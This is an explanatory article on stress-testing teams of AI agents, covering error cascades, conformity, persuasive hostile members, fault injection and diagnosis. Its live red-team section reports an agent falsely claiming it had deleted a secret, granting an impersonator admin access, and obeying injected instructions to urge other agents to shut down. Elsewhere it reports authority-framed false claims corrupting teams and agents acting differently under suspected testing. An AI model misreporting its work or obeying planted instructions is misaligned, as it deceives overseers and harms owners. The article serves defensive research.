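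Trimming by score is also less reliable than trimming by size, because an agent has to judge whether an answer is good instead of just comparing numbers. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them. This judgement may be harder in practice than in their tests, where the faulty agents repeated a weak model's wrong answers and didn't try to persuade anyone.

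*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) tested these defences against a hostile member trained to persuade. Three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B first played a number game that ended as soon as they agreed, then debated multiple-choice questions.

| | Agreement in the number game | Correct answers in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46% | 69% |
| Attack, no defence | 14% | 25% |
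| Attack, W-MSR | 23% | 46% |
| Attack, confidence-weighted voting | 14% | 32% |
| Attack, Self-Anchored Consensus | 14% | 37% |

Even without an attack, the three agents agreed on a number less than half the time, though one of them was told to be stubborn. In this game, Self-Anchored Consensus lowered that rate to 25%, probably because scoring answers makes little sense when no number is better than another.

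Correct answers alone do not explain the success on maths problems. The debate questions also had correct answers, yet one persuasive member led the others to abandon many of them. A correct answer protects a team only if its members can recognise it, and the debate questions were hard for a model of this size.

Retraining the honest agents worked much better than filtering their messages. Ju and colleagues used examples of the attack to train them to keep the answers they would have given without it. Accuracy under attack rose to 69%, and the agents also resisted a persuader they had not met in training. But the attacker had no chance to adapt to the retrained agents, and one that did adapt might still find arguments that work on them.

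## How one error spreads through a team

Agents that vote or debate all work on the same question, so they can compare their answers. In most teams, agents instead build on each other's work, and a mistake in one part can spoil everything that depends on it.

Such a cascade has four steps. Suppose someone on the forum mentions a novel only to complain about it, and the worker in the book-finding team reports it as a recommendation. The verifier finds the title in the post and approves it. Another agent reads the approved list, concludes that the user likes long historical novels, and chooses more books on that basis. Finally, an ordering agent buys three of them.

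By the last step, deleting the original title from the list no longer helps. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by counting an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output either states or implies the claim, or reaches a conclusion that would fail without it. The order for three historical novels meets the second condition although it never mentions the first book, so a tester who only searches the messages for that title would miss the error.

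### A simple model

Suppose a task passes through *k* handoffs. At each one, an agent introduces an error with probability *p*, and a check catches that error with probability *d*. An error then gets through a given handoff with probability *p*(1 − *d*), so the chance of a clean result is:

(1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*k*

If agents introduce an error at 5% of handoffs, the results are:

| Share of errors caught | Clean results after 5 handoffs | Clean results after 20 handoffs |
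|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 36% |
| 60% | 90% | 67% |
| 90% | 98% | 90% |

A team with 20 handoffs therefore needs to catch about 90% of errors to do as well as a team with five handoffs that catches 60%.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) applies similar reasoning to workers that report to a central agent. It assumes that the workers' errors are independent, that the central agent catches them at a constant rate and that any remaining error spoils the result. With the same 5% error rate, a team of five workers would fail 4.5 times as often as one worker if nobody checked, and 1.9 times as often if the central agent caught 60% of errors.

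Alongside its model, the paper cites much larger figures from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025). *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold under a central coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

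That range doesn't show the large differences between tasks. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, so the team failed 0.57 times as often. On a planning game, independent agents failed 1.92 times as often as a single agent. The models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

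Later agents also sometimes remove errors that earlier ones missed, whereas the simple model treats a missed error as permanent. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) followed unsupported claims through chains of three agents and found that the hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. However, each handoff also slightly lowered factual consistency and response quality.

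If three later agents each had an independent 60% chance of catching an error, only 6.4% of errors would survive all three. If the chance instead fell to 30% for the second agent and 10% for the third, because they had the same weaknesses or trusted the earlier approvals, about 25% would survive. A model with a constant *d* can therefore make a team with many reviewers look much safer than it is.

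### Shared blind spots

Taking the majority of three independent answers to the same question protects well against errors. If each answer is wrong 5% of the time, at least two are wrong only 0.7% of the time. But if one error in five comes from a weakness that all three agents share, the majority is wrong about 1.5% of the time, twice as often. If they share every weakness, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, the same as a single agent.

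This protection also requires agents to answer the same question. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that agents working on different subtasks provide no redundancy, because the result is right only if every part is right. For example, adding an agent to look for cookbooks doesn't protect the list of novels from errors.

Using models from different companies may not make their answers independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 did so 99.87% of the time, although neither company has publicly described a direct link between them. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors. These models are old, but the pattern is a reason to doubt that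 better models alone will solve the problem.

Tests with planted errors can miss this weakness. Suppose a verifier catches 60% of the false titles that a tester inserts but only 20% of those its own worker produces. The test would put *d* at 0.6, but in normal use it would be 0.2. Testers can check for this gap by collecting the worker's natural mistakes from clean runs and giving them to the verifier separately.

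### Deferring to the majority

Agents can also give up a correct answer because others disagree, a failure that Reid and colleagues call conformity bias. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested 12 models with seven peers each and varied how many peers opposed the wrong answer. The table shows how often the models conformed to the wrong answer.

| Peers supporting the wrong answer | Small models (up to 4 billion parameters) | Medium (7–14 billion) | Large (27 billion or more) |
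|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

In psychological experiments, a single ally is often enough to help a person resist a group. The large models also conformed less as soon as one peer disagreed with the group. The small and medium models mostly went along with the wrong answer until its supporters had almost lost their majority. Only two of the models were small, so their figures are the least certain.

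An agent that gives in to its peers may still hold the information behind its original answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact. For example, naming the capital of the country where someone was born requires knowing the country. Scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, and the researchers looked for the intermediate fact in the model's internal activity. Agents that adopted the majority's answer still represented the fact behind their original answer.

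One model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when that answer was hidden. A team that trims old messages to save space could cause the same problem by accident.

Discussion can still be better than a vote. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) models the choice between them using a single agent's accuracy and how often agents withhold disagreement. Discussion can correct an initial majority that is wrong, but only if the rate of withholding is below a critical level. A simple precaution is to record every agent's answer before the discussion starts, so that dissent isn't lost if the agents later agree.

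### Following an error through a team

Xie and colleagues measured the spread directly in six widely used agent frameworks. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the standing instructions of the agent that starts the work, then counted how many agents relied on it. In five of the frameworks, every agent eventually did, even in some teams with a reviewer.

This tests how far an accepted error spreads more than whether agents accept errors, since agents are supposed to trust their standing instructions and have little reason to doubt an outdated notice. In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims into ordinary messages. A plainly worded claim usually corrupted fewer than 12% of final results. When they presented the claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator, it corrupted 85–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth, CrewAI.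 A claim's apparent authority therefore mattered far more than whether it had a path to spread along.

How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two frameworks with a central agent, an error that started there reached every agent. An error that started with a worker reached 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, because it could spread only if the central agent accepted it.

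To describe the spread, Xie and colleagues borrow a model from the study of epidemics. An agent that reads an affected colleague's message adopts the error with probability β, and an affected agent drops it with probability δ in each round. If several colleagues repeat the error, the chances accumulate:

chance of adoption = 1 − (1 − β)^(number of affected colleagues)

For teams in which everyone talks to everyone, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With these values, an agent adopts the error 37% of the time if one colleague is affected, 60% if two are and 84% if four are. The very low δ means agents almost never dropped the error once they had adopted it.

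A small error tends to grow when βρ is greater than δ, where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. In a fully connected team of four, ρ is 3, so βρ is 1.11, more than 40 times δ. The rule works less well for one-way chains, where ρ is zero. This suggests no growth, yet an error can still pass from the first agent to the last.

Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections are harder. When someone intervened at step 2, the team had produced the equivalent of one round of affected work, compared with 3.9 rounds at step 6. But this figure counts the work done before the correction, so it would rise with later intervention even if every correction succeeded.

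Other evidence suggests that early claims do have an advantage. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, analysed over 1.5 million interactions in teams of 8 to 512 agents. Claims that attracted attention early went on to attract more, and as teams grew, merging separate lines of work fell behind starting new ones. The study tracked activity, not errors, but a false claim that gets attention early could benefit in the same way.

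Errors can also spread through shared files. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that hostile content in these files reached 60–80% of agents over up to eight handoffs.

### Why studies disagree about team structure

The successful teams in three studies discussed earlier had something in common, although the studies label their structures differently and so appear to recommend different ones. Hierarchical teams did best in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, and "flat" teams did best in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. Jia and colleagues favoured loops with a critic, which they say neutralised over 40% of the faults that made linear teams collapse.

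| Study | The team that did best | The fault | What could still correct the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | "Hierarchical": an agent that compares or reviews others' answers | One worker makes errors | Other answers to the same question |
| Zhou and colleagues | "Flat": a chain with a second route for the evidence | Messages get lost or damaged | An undamaged copy of the evidence |
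| Jia and colleagues | A loop in which a critic returns faulty work | Faulty instructions and planted errors | A new attempt at the answer |

Huang and colleagues attribute their result to the top agent seeing several versions of the answer. The supervisor in Zhou's hierarchical team had only one worker, so it had no other answer to compare. It did no better than a chain, as we would expect if the benefit comes from seeing several answers.

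Zhou's own results support the importance of a second route, because having one made almost no difference when the fault came before the routes split. If the shape of the team were responsible, the timing of the fault should have mattered much less.

The faulty agent's position also matters. In Huang's main comparison, the faulty agent was always a debater or another worker, never the judge or critic that gave the final answer. Xie's results suggest that the hierarchy would have done much worse with a faulty agent at the top.

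Having several agents answer helps only if their answers are compared. In the "independent" teams that Kim and colleagues tested, software simply joined the agents' outputs. On a web research test, these teams did 35% worse than a single agent, while teams with a coordinator did about as well as one. But on command-line tasks, the coordinated teams did 19% worse than a single agent and the independent teams did 2% better. Those results come from only 20 tasks per configuration. Coordination also used up much of the computing budget, so comparing answers isn't always worth the computation.

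McAllister's linear teams also recovered from sabotage after gaining a final "Fixer". They had neither a second route nor several answers, but the Fixer could solve a short programming problem from scratch. The successful teams all have an agent that can change the result and has access to something the fault has not damaged, whether another answer, a copy of the evidence or the original problem.

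This explanation fits all three studies, but none of them tested it directly. A researcher could test it by giving Zhou's supervisor a second worker on the same task and removing one debater from Huang's team. If the explanation is right, the two "hierarchical" teams should swap places.

### Finding where a cascade began

After a failure, the agent that produced the wrong result is often not the one that made the original mistake. Investigators need names for what can go wrong, and the most widely used set is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They derived its 14 types of failure from more than 150 records of real team runs and sorted them into three groups:

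- specification issues, such as an agent that departs from its role
- misalignment between agents, such as one that withholds a fact its colleagues need
- verification failures, such as a skipped check

A single cascade can include all three kinds of failure. In the book-finding team, a vague definition of "recommended" might allow the error, the worker might leave the critical part of the post out of its message, and the verifier might check only that the title appears. Investigators can use MAST to describe these failures, but they still have to decide which one to fix.

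One way to find the decisive step is to replay the run with one step corrected and everything before it unchanged. If the team now succeeds, that step probably mattered. *AgenTracer*, a method described in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, uses such replays to assign responsibility to particular agents and steps.

Random variation can make this misleading. Suppose a replay with no useful correction succeeds 20% of the time by luck. An investigator who replays ten harmless steps once each then has an 89% chance of blaming at least one of them. Replaying each step several times reduces this risk, but every replay requires another partial run.

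Replaying every failure would take too much computation, so researchers also train models to find the cause by reading the record of a run. This training needs many failures with known causes. *AEGIS* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) creates them by taking successful runs and having a language model insert one or more of the 14 MAST failures. The language model either changes what an agent reads or replaces what the agent writes. *AEGIS* keeps only the runs in which the team then fails, which gives 9,533 labelled failures.

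The measure of diagnosis accuracy is F1, which combines the share of accusations that are correct and the share of true causes found. A perfect score is 100. The table shows scores for a Qwen2.5-14B model before and after training, alongside the best general-purpose model on each measure. Who&When is an older set of 184 failures that people labelled.

| What the model had to name | Qwen2.5-14B before training | After training | Best general-purpose model |
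|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis: the faulty agents | 35.8 | 76.5 | 42.0 |
| Aegis: the agents and their errors | 5.5 | 16.6 | 7.9 |
| Who&When: the faulty agents | 49.9 | 51.1 | 55.6 |
| Who&When: the agents and their errors | 0.0 | 4.0 | 8.1 |

Training more than doubled the score for naming the faulty agent on Aegis but raised it by barely a point on Who&When. The trained model may have learned to recognise the style of the inserted errors more than the signs of a real mistake. Kong and colleagues noticed a similar problem with longer training, which kept improving results on Aegis while results on Who&When declined.

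Some Aegis labels may also be wrong. Kong and colleagues set the agents' temperature to zero and assumed that any new failure came from the inserted error, but runs can differ by chance even at that setting. When they inserted several errors, they labeled all of them as causes, although one may have been enough.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* introduced AgentChaosBench in August 2026 to test whether models can diagnose faults in the agents' surroundings, such as broken tools and misdirected requests. The benchmark has 250 runs that each contain one of ten faults and 25 runs without any. The best of five models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, named the right fault in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It located the faulty component in 31% of cases and got both right in 22%. The other four were small or medium-sized Qwen models, and the test didn't include the leading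 models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

Faults that left an error message were easy to recognise. DeepSeek-V4-Pro included the right answer among its top three guesses in 24 of 25 runs with a failed tool, but in only one of 25 runs with a bypassed guardrail (a safety check that should have blocked a request). In the guardrail runs, the record showed only that the request had passed.

Comparing a faulty run with a clean run of the same task makes some faults easier to identify. For Qwen3-14B, the comparison raised the share of correct top-three guesses by 55 percentage points when an oversized reply had flooded an agent's memory, and by 35 points when a tool was slow. Both faults are easy to see beside a clean run. The comparison didn't help with bypassed guardrails, because the check passes in both runs, and it made corrupted tool outputs harder to identify.

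Teams can make the search easier by recording where claims come from while they work. Xie and colleagues built a layer that splits each message into separate claims, links them to earlier ones and blocks any that contradict what the team has confirmed. It kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. Investigators can also apply it to old logs and follow the links backwards, for example from the purchase of three historical novels to the forum post that prompted it. But if the agent that chose the novels never wrote down its assumption about the user's taste, that link will be missing.

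## How far test results carry over to real deployments

In most of these experiments, researchers created the fault themselves, so the results show how often a team fails once the fault occurs. A company also needs to know how often the fault will occur. Suppose a missing forum name makes the book-finding team fail 45% of the tasks it would otherwise complete. The team would lose about 0.5% of those tasks if one user in 100 forgot the name, and 9% if one in five did. A stress test measures only the 45%, which may change in real use.

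### Faults drawn from recorded incidents

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (October 2026) takes its faults from bug reports, whereas testers often choose faults by imagining what could go wrong. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format in which agents send requests to tools and receive the results. Because the format is standard, one piece of software, MCP-Injector, can sit between any such agent and its tools and insert faults into the replies.

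The researchers collected 57,240 discussions of bugs and proposed changes from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools. GPT-4o sorted them by type of failure and by how long the failure lasted. Most described no failure, but 13,824 described one that MCP-Injector could imitate:

| Fault | Share of usable reports |
|---|---|
| The tool returns an error message | 71.2% |
| The tool returns wrong or unusable content | 19.1% |
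| The reply is late or never arrives | 9.7% |

About 91% of these faults were permanent, meaning that they recurred on every call until someone fixed the cause.

The experiment tested single agents on 25 tasks, using two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. A third of the 1,350 runs had faults. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them. The agents still finished about 93% of the faulted runs, so a tester who counted only finished runs would have missed most of the damage.

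The larger model did no better than the smaller one. It finished 91.1% of its faulted runs, compared with 95.6%, and the gap could be due to chance. The program that ran the agent may matter more. Agents built with LangChain kept the largest share of their normal score, but they faced only 2.3 faults per run, compared with 8.6 for agents run by the program that made the most tool calls.

Some high scores were misleading. One agent scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task even though it converted units from memory instead of using the tool. Such answers made up 6% of the runs with faults and were nearly as common in the runs without them.

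Drawing faults from developers' reports makes the mix less arbitrary, but developers are more likely to report a fault that keeps happening than a glitch that disappears. The true share of permanent faults is therefore probably below 91%. In a study of 18 space missions, cited for comparison, 61.4% of software faults were reliably repeatable. The reports also don't show how often tool calls fail, only how common each fault is relative to the others.

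The faults that agents encountered also differed from the records. Temporary faults made up almost 9% of the reports but only 9 of the 1,905 faults injected (0.5%). This is partly because a permanent fault occurs on every call, and partly because the software triggered on-and-off faults less often than expected from the records.

MCP-Injector also leaves out cut-off replies and results with missing parts. These faults did the most damage in the AgentChaos tests and caused most of the silent failures that Zhou and colleagues found. Building a similar profile for teams would require incident records that hardly any company has yet. MAST lists the ways teams fail, but not how often each occurs in companies' own systems.

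### Small tasks and short runs

The same mix of faults can do much more damage on one task than on another. In the MCP study, scores fell by 19% on a unit-conversion task and by 97% on one that relied on live data about popular games. The average drop of 60% would be a poor estimate for a company whose agents do either kind of work.

Reid and colleagues also warn that testing an agent with three tools can't show that it would choose badly among 30, and that testing with tidy inputs misses problems that arise with messy ones. Results from games are similarly limited as a guide to ordinary work. Adding detail to a simulation doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the simulation can resemble companies in general and still be hard to match to a particular one.

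Short test runs miss failures that build up over time. An agent's choices depend on the messages and events it has already seen, so it may behave differently after several rounds. One remedy is to change the situation partway through a run. *When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulated relief operation.

In the main example, two agents are repairing a water network when the priority changes to delivering bottled water. Agent A replies "Understood" but continues the repair. Agent B has lost its connection, so it never hears of the change and also continues. If both eventually deliver the water, the final result looks the same as if they had switched at once. The two failures also need different fixes, since a better connection would help only Agent B. The testbed therefore records separately when each agent receives the notice, acknowledges it, changes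 its plan and acts.

Kim and colleagues also tested a rule that makes an agent pass on pending notices before it continues its own work. The team finished the task in all four test settings with the rule and in one of four without it. Four settings are too few to rule out chance, and each team had only one language-model agent, which ran on a small model, and two scripted teammates.

### Several stresses at once

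A hurried manager may send a request that is vague, too long and full of outdated figures. Testing one fault at a time makes the cause of a failure clear, but it can't show how faults combine. If a contradiction alone lowers a team's score by five points and an overlong request lowers it by ten, the two together might lower it by 15 points or 30.

De la Chica, Vera and Rodríguez (2026), in *When Stress Becomes Signal*, present CAFE, a method that varies four stresses together: contradictory evidence, too much information, ambiguous references and outdated facts. They wrote 50 requests for a risk assessment of a bank and made ten stressed versions of each, choosing the strength of each stress at random. An automatic judge scored the answers from 0 to 1.

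| Design | Clean requests | Stressed requests | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.831 | 0.566 | 31.8% |
| Four specialists and a lead agent | 0.814 | 0.547 | 32.8% |
| Debate | 0.834 | 0.553 | 33.7% |
| Debate with a controller | 0.821 | 0.553 | 32.6% |
| Three analysts and a consensus builder | 0.840 | 0.543 | 35.4% |

The teams held up no better than the single agent. All five designs lost about a third of their score. The main text doesn't name the language model they ran on.

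CAFE then fits an equation that predicts the score from the strength of the stresses. With only two stresses, it would look like this:

score = *a* + *b*₁ × conflict + *b*₂ × load + *c* × conflict × load

If *c* is negative, the two stresses together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. The full equation includes all six pairs of stresses and terms for nonlinear effects. On average, it explained 45–49% of the variation in scores, depending on the design. The main results don't give the sizes of the paired effects, so they don't show whether these stresses make each other worse.

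De la Chica and colleagues instead use the equation in reverse, inferring how much stress the system was effectively under from each answer's scores. For all five designs, the inferred stress varied more than the applied stress. They see this as a sign that a future system could learn from stress and improve.

Noise is a simpler explanation. The equation leaves more than half of the variation in scores unexplained, and using it in reverse to estimate stress from scores can make that variation look like differences in stress. Repeating the analysis on simulated scores with the same amount of noise but no extra variation in stress would show how large a difference to expect by chance. Mixing stresses at random is useful whatever that check shows, and testers could use it on tasks other than banking.

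### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may behave more carefully if it thinks someone is testing it. *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) reports on a live exercise in which researchers tried to break a group of agents. One researcher emailed two of them, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, and claimed that he was their owner and that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. One agent replied, "If this is a test of whether I'll fall for social engineering: I won't."

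Both agents appeared to pass by refusing to cooperate, but they confirmed their owner's identity by asking the same account that the email described as stolen. They also never seriously considered that the email might be true, so an owner who had really lost his accounts could not have regained control.

This exchange can't show whether the agents acted differently because they suspected a test. To find out, a tester would need matched runs that differ only in how strongly they hint at a test. Testers can also remove obvious clues. For example, MCP-Injector labels the replies it has altered so that logging software can tell them from real faults, and testers who use it should keep that label hidden from the agent.

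Warning agents of an adversary may change their behaviour even if there is none, as the number game by Berdoz and colleagues suggests. Testers can separate the effect of the warning from that of the attacker by testing each without the other. Reid and colleagues suggest rewording the agents' instructions without changing their meaning. If the new wording changes the result as much as the fault does, the result may not hold after the next edit to the instructions.

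### Staged testing and safety factors

No single test avoids all of these problems, so Reid and colleagues recommend four stages, each with more exposure to real consequences:

1. Simple simulated scenarios give early clues about how the agents interact.
2. A sandbox adds realistic tools and constraints but stays cut off from the outside world.
3. A pilot does real work on a small scale, with extra safeguards and human supervision.
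4. Full deployment continues with monitoring for both known and unexpected failures.

If the results of one stage of testing contradict those of the stage before, the tester should find out why before going further. A successful pilot can still be misleading, because the people supervising it may fix coordination problems that would persist without them.

For predictions from a simulation, the guide proposes a safety factor:

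estimated failure rate in deployment = failure rate in simulation (*p*) × safety factor (*n*)

Suppose the book-finding team orders the wrong book in 4 of 200 simulated runs, a rate of 2%. With a safety factor of 5, the company should plan for a rate of 10%. The guide recommends a small factor for a well-checked simulation of a simple setting and a larger one for a complex setting.

The 10% estimate depends on the factor of 5, which is a judgement about how realistic the simulation is, not a measurement. Someone more confident in the simulation might choose 3 and get 6%, while someone more cautious might choose 10 and get 20%. Chance adds further uncertainty, because 4 failures in 200 runs are compatible with a true simulated rate of about 0.5% to 5%. The formula can also give impossible answers, since a simulated rate of 30% multiplied by 5 gives a predicted failure rate of 150%.

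Pilot data can give a better estimate of the factor. If 6 of 100 pilot runs fail, the observed factor is 3, but this is a rough figure because so few runs failed.

The method is least useful for rare failures. If none of the 200 simulated runs fails, the estimate is zero whatever factor the company chooses. Yet a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has an 82% chance of not appearing in 200. It is safer to multiply the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate. With no failures in *N* runs, that limit is about 3 ÷ *N*, or 1.5% for 200 runs, and a factor of 5 raises it to 7.5%.

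Testers would need about 30,000 simulated runs without a failure to show that it occurs less than once in 10,000 runs. Reid and colleagues therefore advise them to provoke rare failures instead of waiting for them. This can show what would happen in such a failure, but it doesn't directly measure how often one would occur.

### Searching for the worst case

With a fixed list of perturbations, a company can repeat the same tests after every change and compare the results. But the list contains only problems that someone thought of. An automated search can find others because it uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one.

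Hui, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a search, *FLARE*, for teams of language-model agents. They observe that developers tend to write only one or two tests for a team's main function. *FLARE* reads the team's source code and lists what each agent should do and how the agents may interact. It then makes random changes to the user's request, the agents' descriptions and the order in which they start, and favours changes that lead to new behaviour. One model looks for failures in the records of these runs, and another checks its findings.

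One of the teams tested makes short videos. Its last agent should produce the video and then end the job, but a setting prevented any agent from speaking twice in a row. The last agent could never send the final message, so the team got stuck in a loop. The usual perturbations don't target a mistake like this, because no agent or message was faulty.

Across 16 open-source teams, *FLARE* found 56 previously unknown failures, while the other testing methods found only two to six crashes each. Those methods covered almost as many of the interactions between agents (87.4%, compared with 96.9% for *FLARE*), so its advantage probably came more from recognising failures that don't cause a crash than from exploring further.

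In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) searched for failures in teams of reinforcement learning agents rather than language models. These agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward, and they estimate how much reward each action will bring. Two agents that share a reward should make similar estimates, so a large disagreement suggests that they may work badly together.

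Their method, DisQ, measures this disagreement at the start of a game. It takes each agent's estimate for its best action and adds up the differences between all pairs of agents. If one agent expects 100 points and the other 20, the gap is 80. DisQ runs only starting positions whose gap is above a threshold, set so that about one in ten qualifies. The positions come from either random sampling or a genetic search, which combines and varies the positions that led to the worst results.

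A game counts as a failure if its reward is no higher than in the worst 5% of randomly chosen games. The table shows failure rates for two of the 16 combinations of game, team size and training method that Gross and colleagues tested.

| How the tester chose positions | A speaker guides a listener to a landmark | Three agents cover three landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Random with DisQ | 11.4% | 3.4% |
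| Genetic search | 10.8% | 20.7% |
| Genetic search with DisQ | 22.7% | 5.9% |

DisQ helped in most combinations. In the speaker game, DisQ with genetic search found 1,008 failures in 4,444 games, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. In the three-agent game, DisQ made both kinds of search worse. In a third game, where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, it made almost no difference, because most failures there involved no large gap at any point.

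Gross and colleagues acknowledge that a low reward may result from one agent playing badly rather than from a failure of the team, so they looked for visible signs of poor coordination. When each agent learned separately, agents collided in 47.6% of failed two-agent landmark games and 21.7% of the others. In the speaker game, the listener ended up nearest the wrong landmark in about 99% of failures, but also in 64% of the other games. The failures are therefore linked to poor coordination, but this method can't show which failures poor coordination caused. A tester could replay a failure with one agent replaced by a stronger player to see whether that agent alone caused it.

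Language-model agents don't produce reward estimates that testers can compare in this way. More generally, a search is designed to find failures, so the share of its tests that fail is not the failure rate in normal use. Some of the changes it makes may never happen in practice. The two approaches work well together because testers can permanently add each realistic failure that a search finds to the fixed list.

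### Two weeks with live agents

For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents fail. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat server and control of their own computers. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models have since replaced both. The researchers could invent new attacks as they went, and they found failures that a short scripted test would probably have missed.

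A tester who reads only an agent's report can mistake a failure for a success. In one case, an agent called Ash agreed to a researcher's request to delete an email containing a secret. It had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its own email program and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner then found the message still in the online mailbox.

Another researcher changed his display name to match that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed the trick in their existing channel because the account number hadn't changed, so it would have passed a test confined to that channel. But when he opened a new private channel under the same name, Ash had no record of its earlier suspicion. It deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave him administrative access.

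In a slower attack, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document, which the researcher could still edit. He later added "holidays" with special instructions, and Ash obeyed them by trying to get other agents to shut down. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being asked. Chu's survey found no benchmark for slow attacks like this one.

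Two agents asked to keep replying to each other were still doing so after nine days. They had used only about 60,000 tokens, but in that time they had designed their own coordination system, and one had set up a permanent background task. A test limited to 50 rounds would have recorded only that time ran out.

The researchers also found some good behavior. One agent refused a researcher's request to move a file, then learned that a second agent had agreed to the same request. It warned the second agent, and the two settled on a more cautious policy. The agents could not have done this in a test that resets them after every task.

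The exercise shows that these failures can happen, but it can't show how often they do, because there were no clean runs for comparison and the researchers did not document every failed attack. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The software was also unreliable, and people prompted most of the agents' actions. In one apparently endless loop, a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep the agents talking. Once a live exercise has revealed such failures, scripted tests can measure how common they are, for example by repeating the impersonation in 100 new channels.

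### What official guidance asks for

No official standard seems to require the four kinds of stress test yet. The Gradient Institute's government-supported guide offers methods that organisations can adapt, not rules. It also recommends that testers work independently of the developers, or at least that testers are rewarded for finding real problems, because developers have deadlines to meet.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to *Agents of Chaos*, the initiative's priorities include agents' identity, authorisation and security. Standards in these areas could help with impersonation, but they wouldn't necessarily cover conflicting goals or withheld information.

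AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives the most specific schedule. In *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, it advises developers to inject faults at least once a month and to test whole workflows as well as single components. Developers should decide beforehand which backup should take over, how much performance loss is acceptable and how quickly the system should recover. A new version that fails a test should not go live. Staff should also practise responding to deliberate failures every three months.

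For the book-finding team, such a rule might require the verifier to reject any title without a supporting post and to get the evidence again within a minute. But the faults AWS names are mainly technical, such as overloaded services and broken network connections. A team could pass all of these tests without anyone checking how it handles a contradictory request or a dishonest member.
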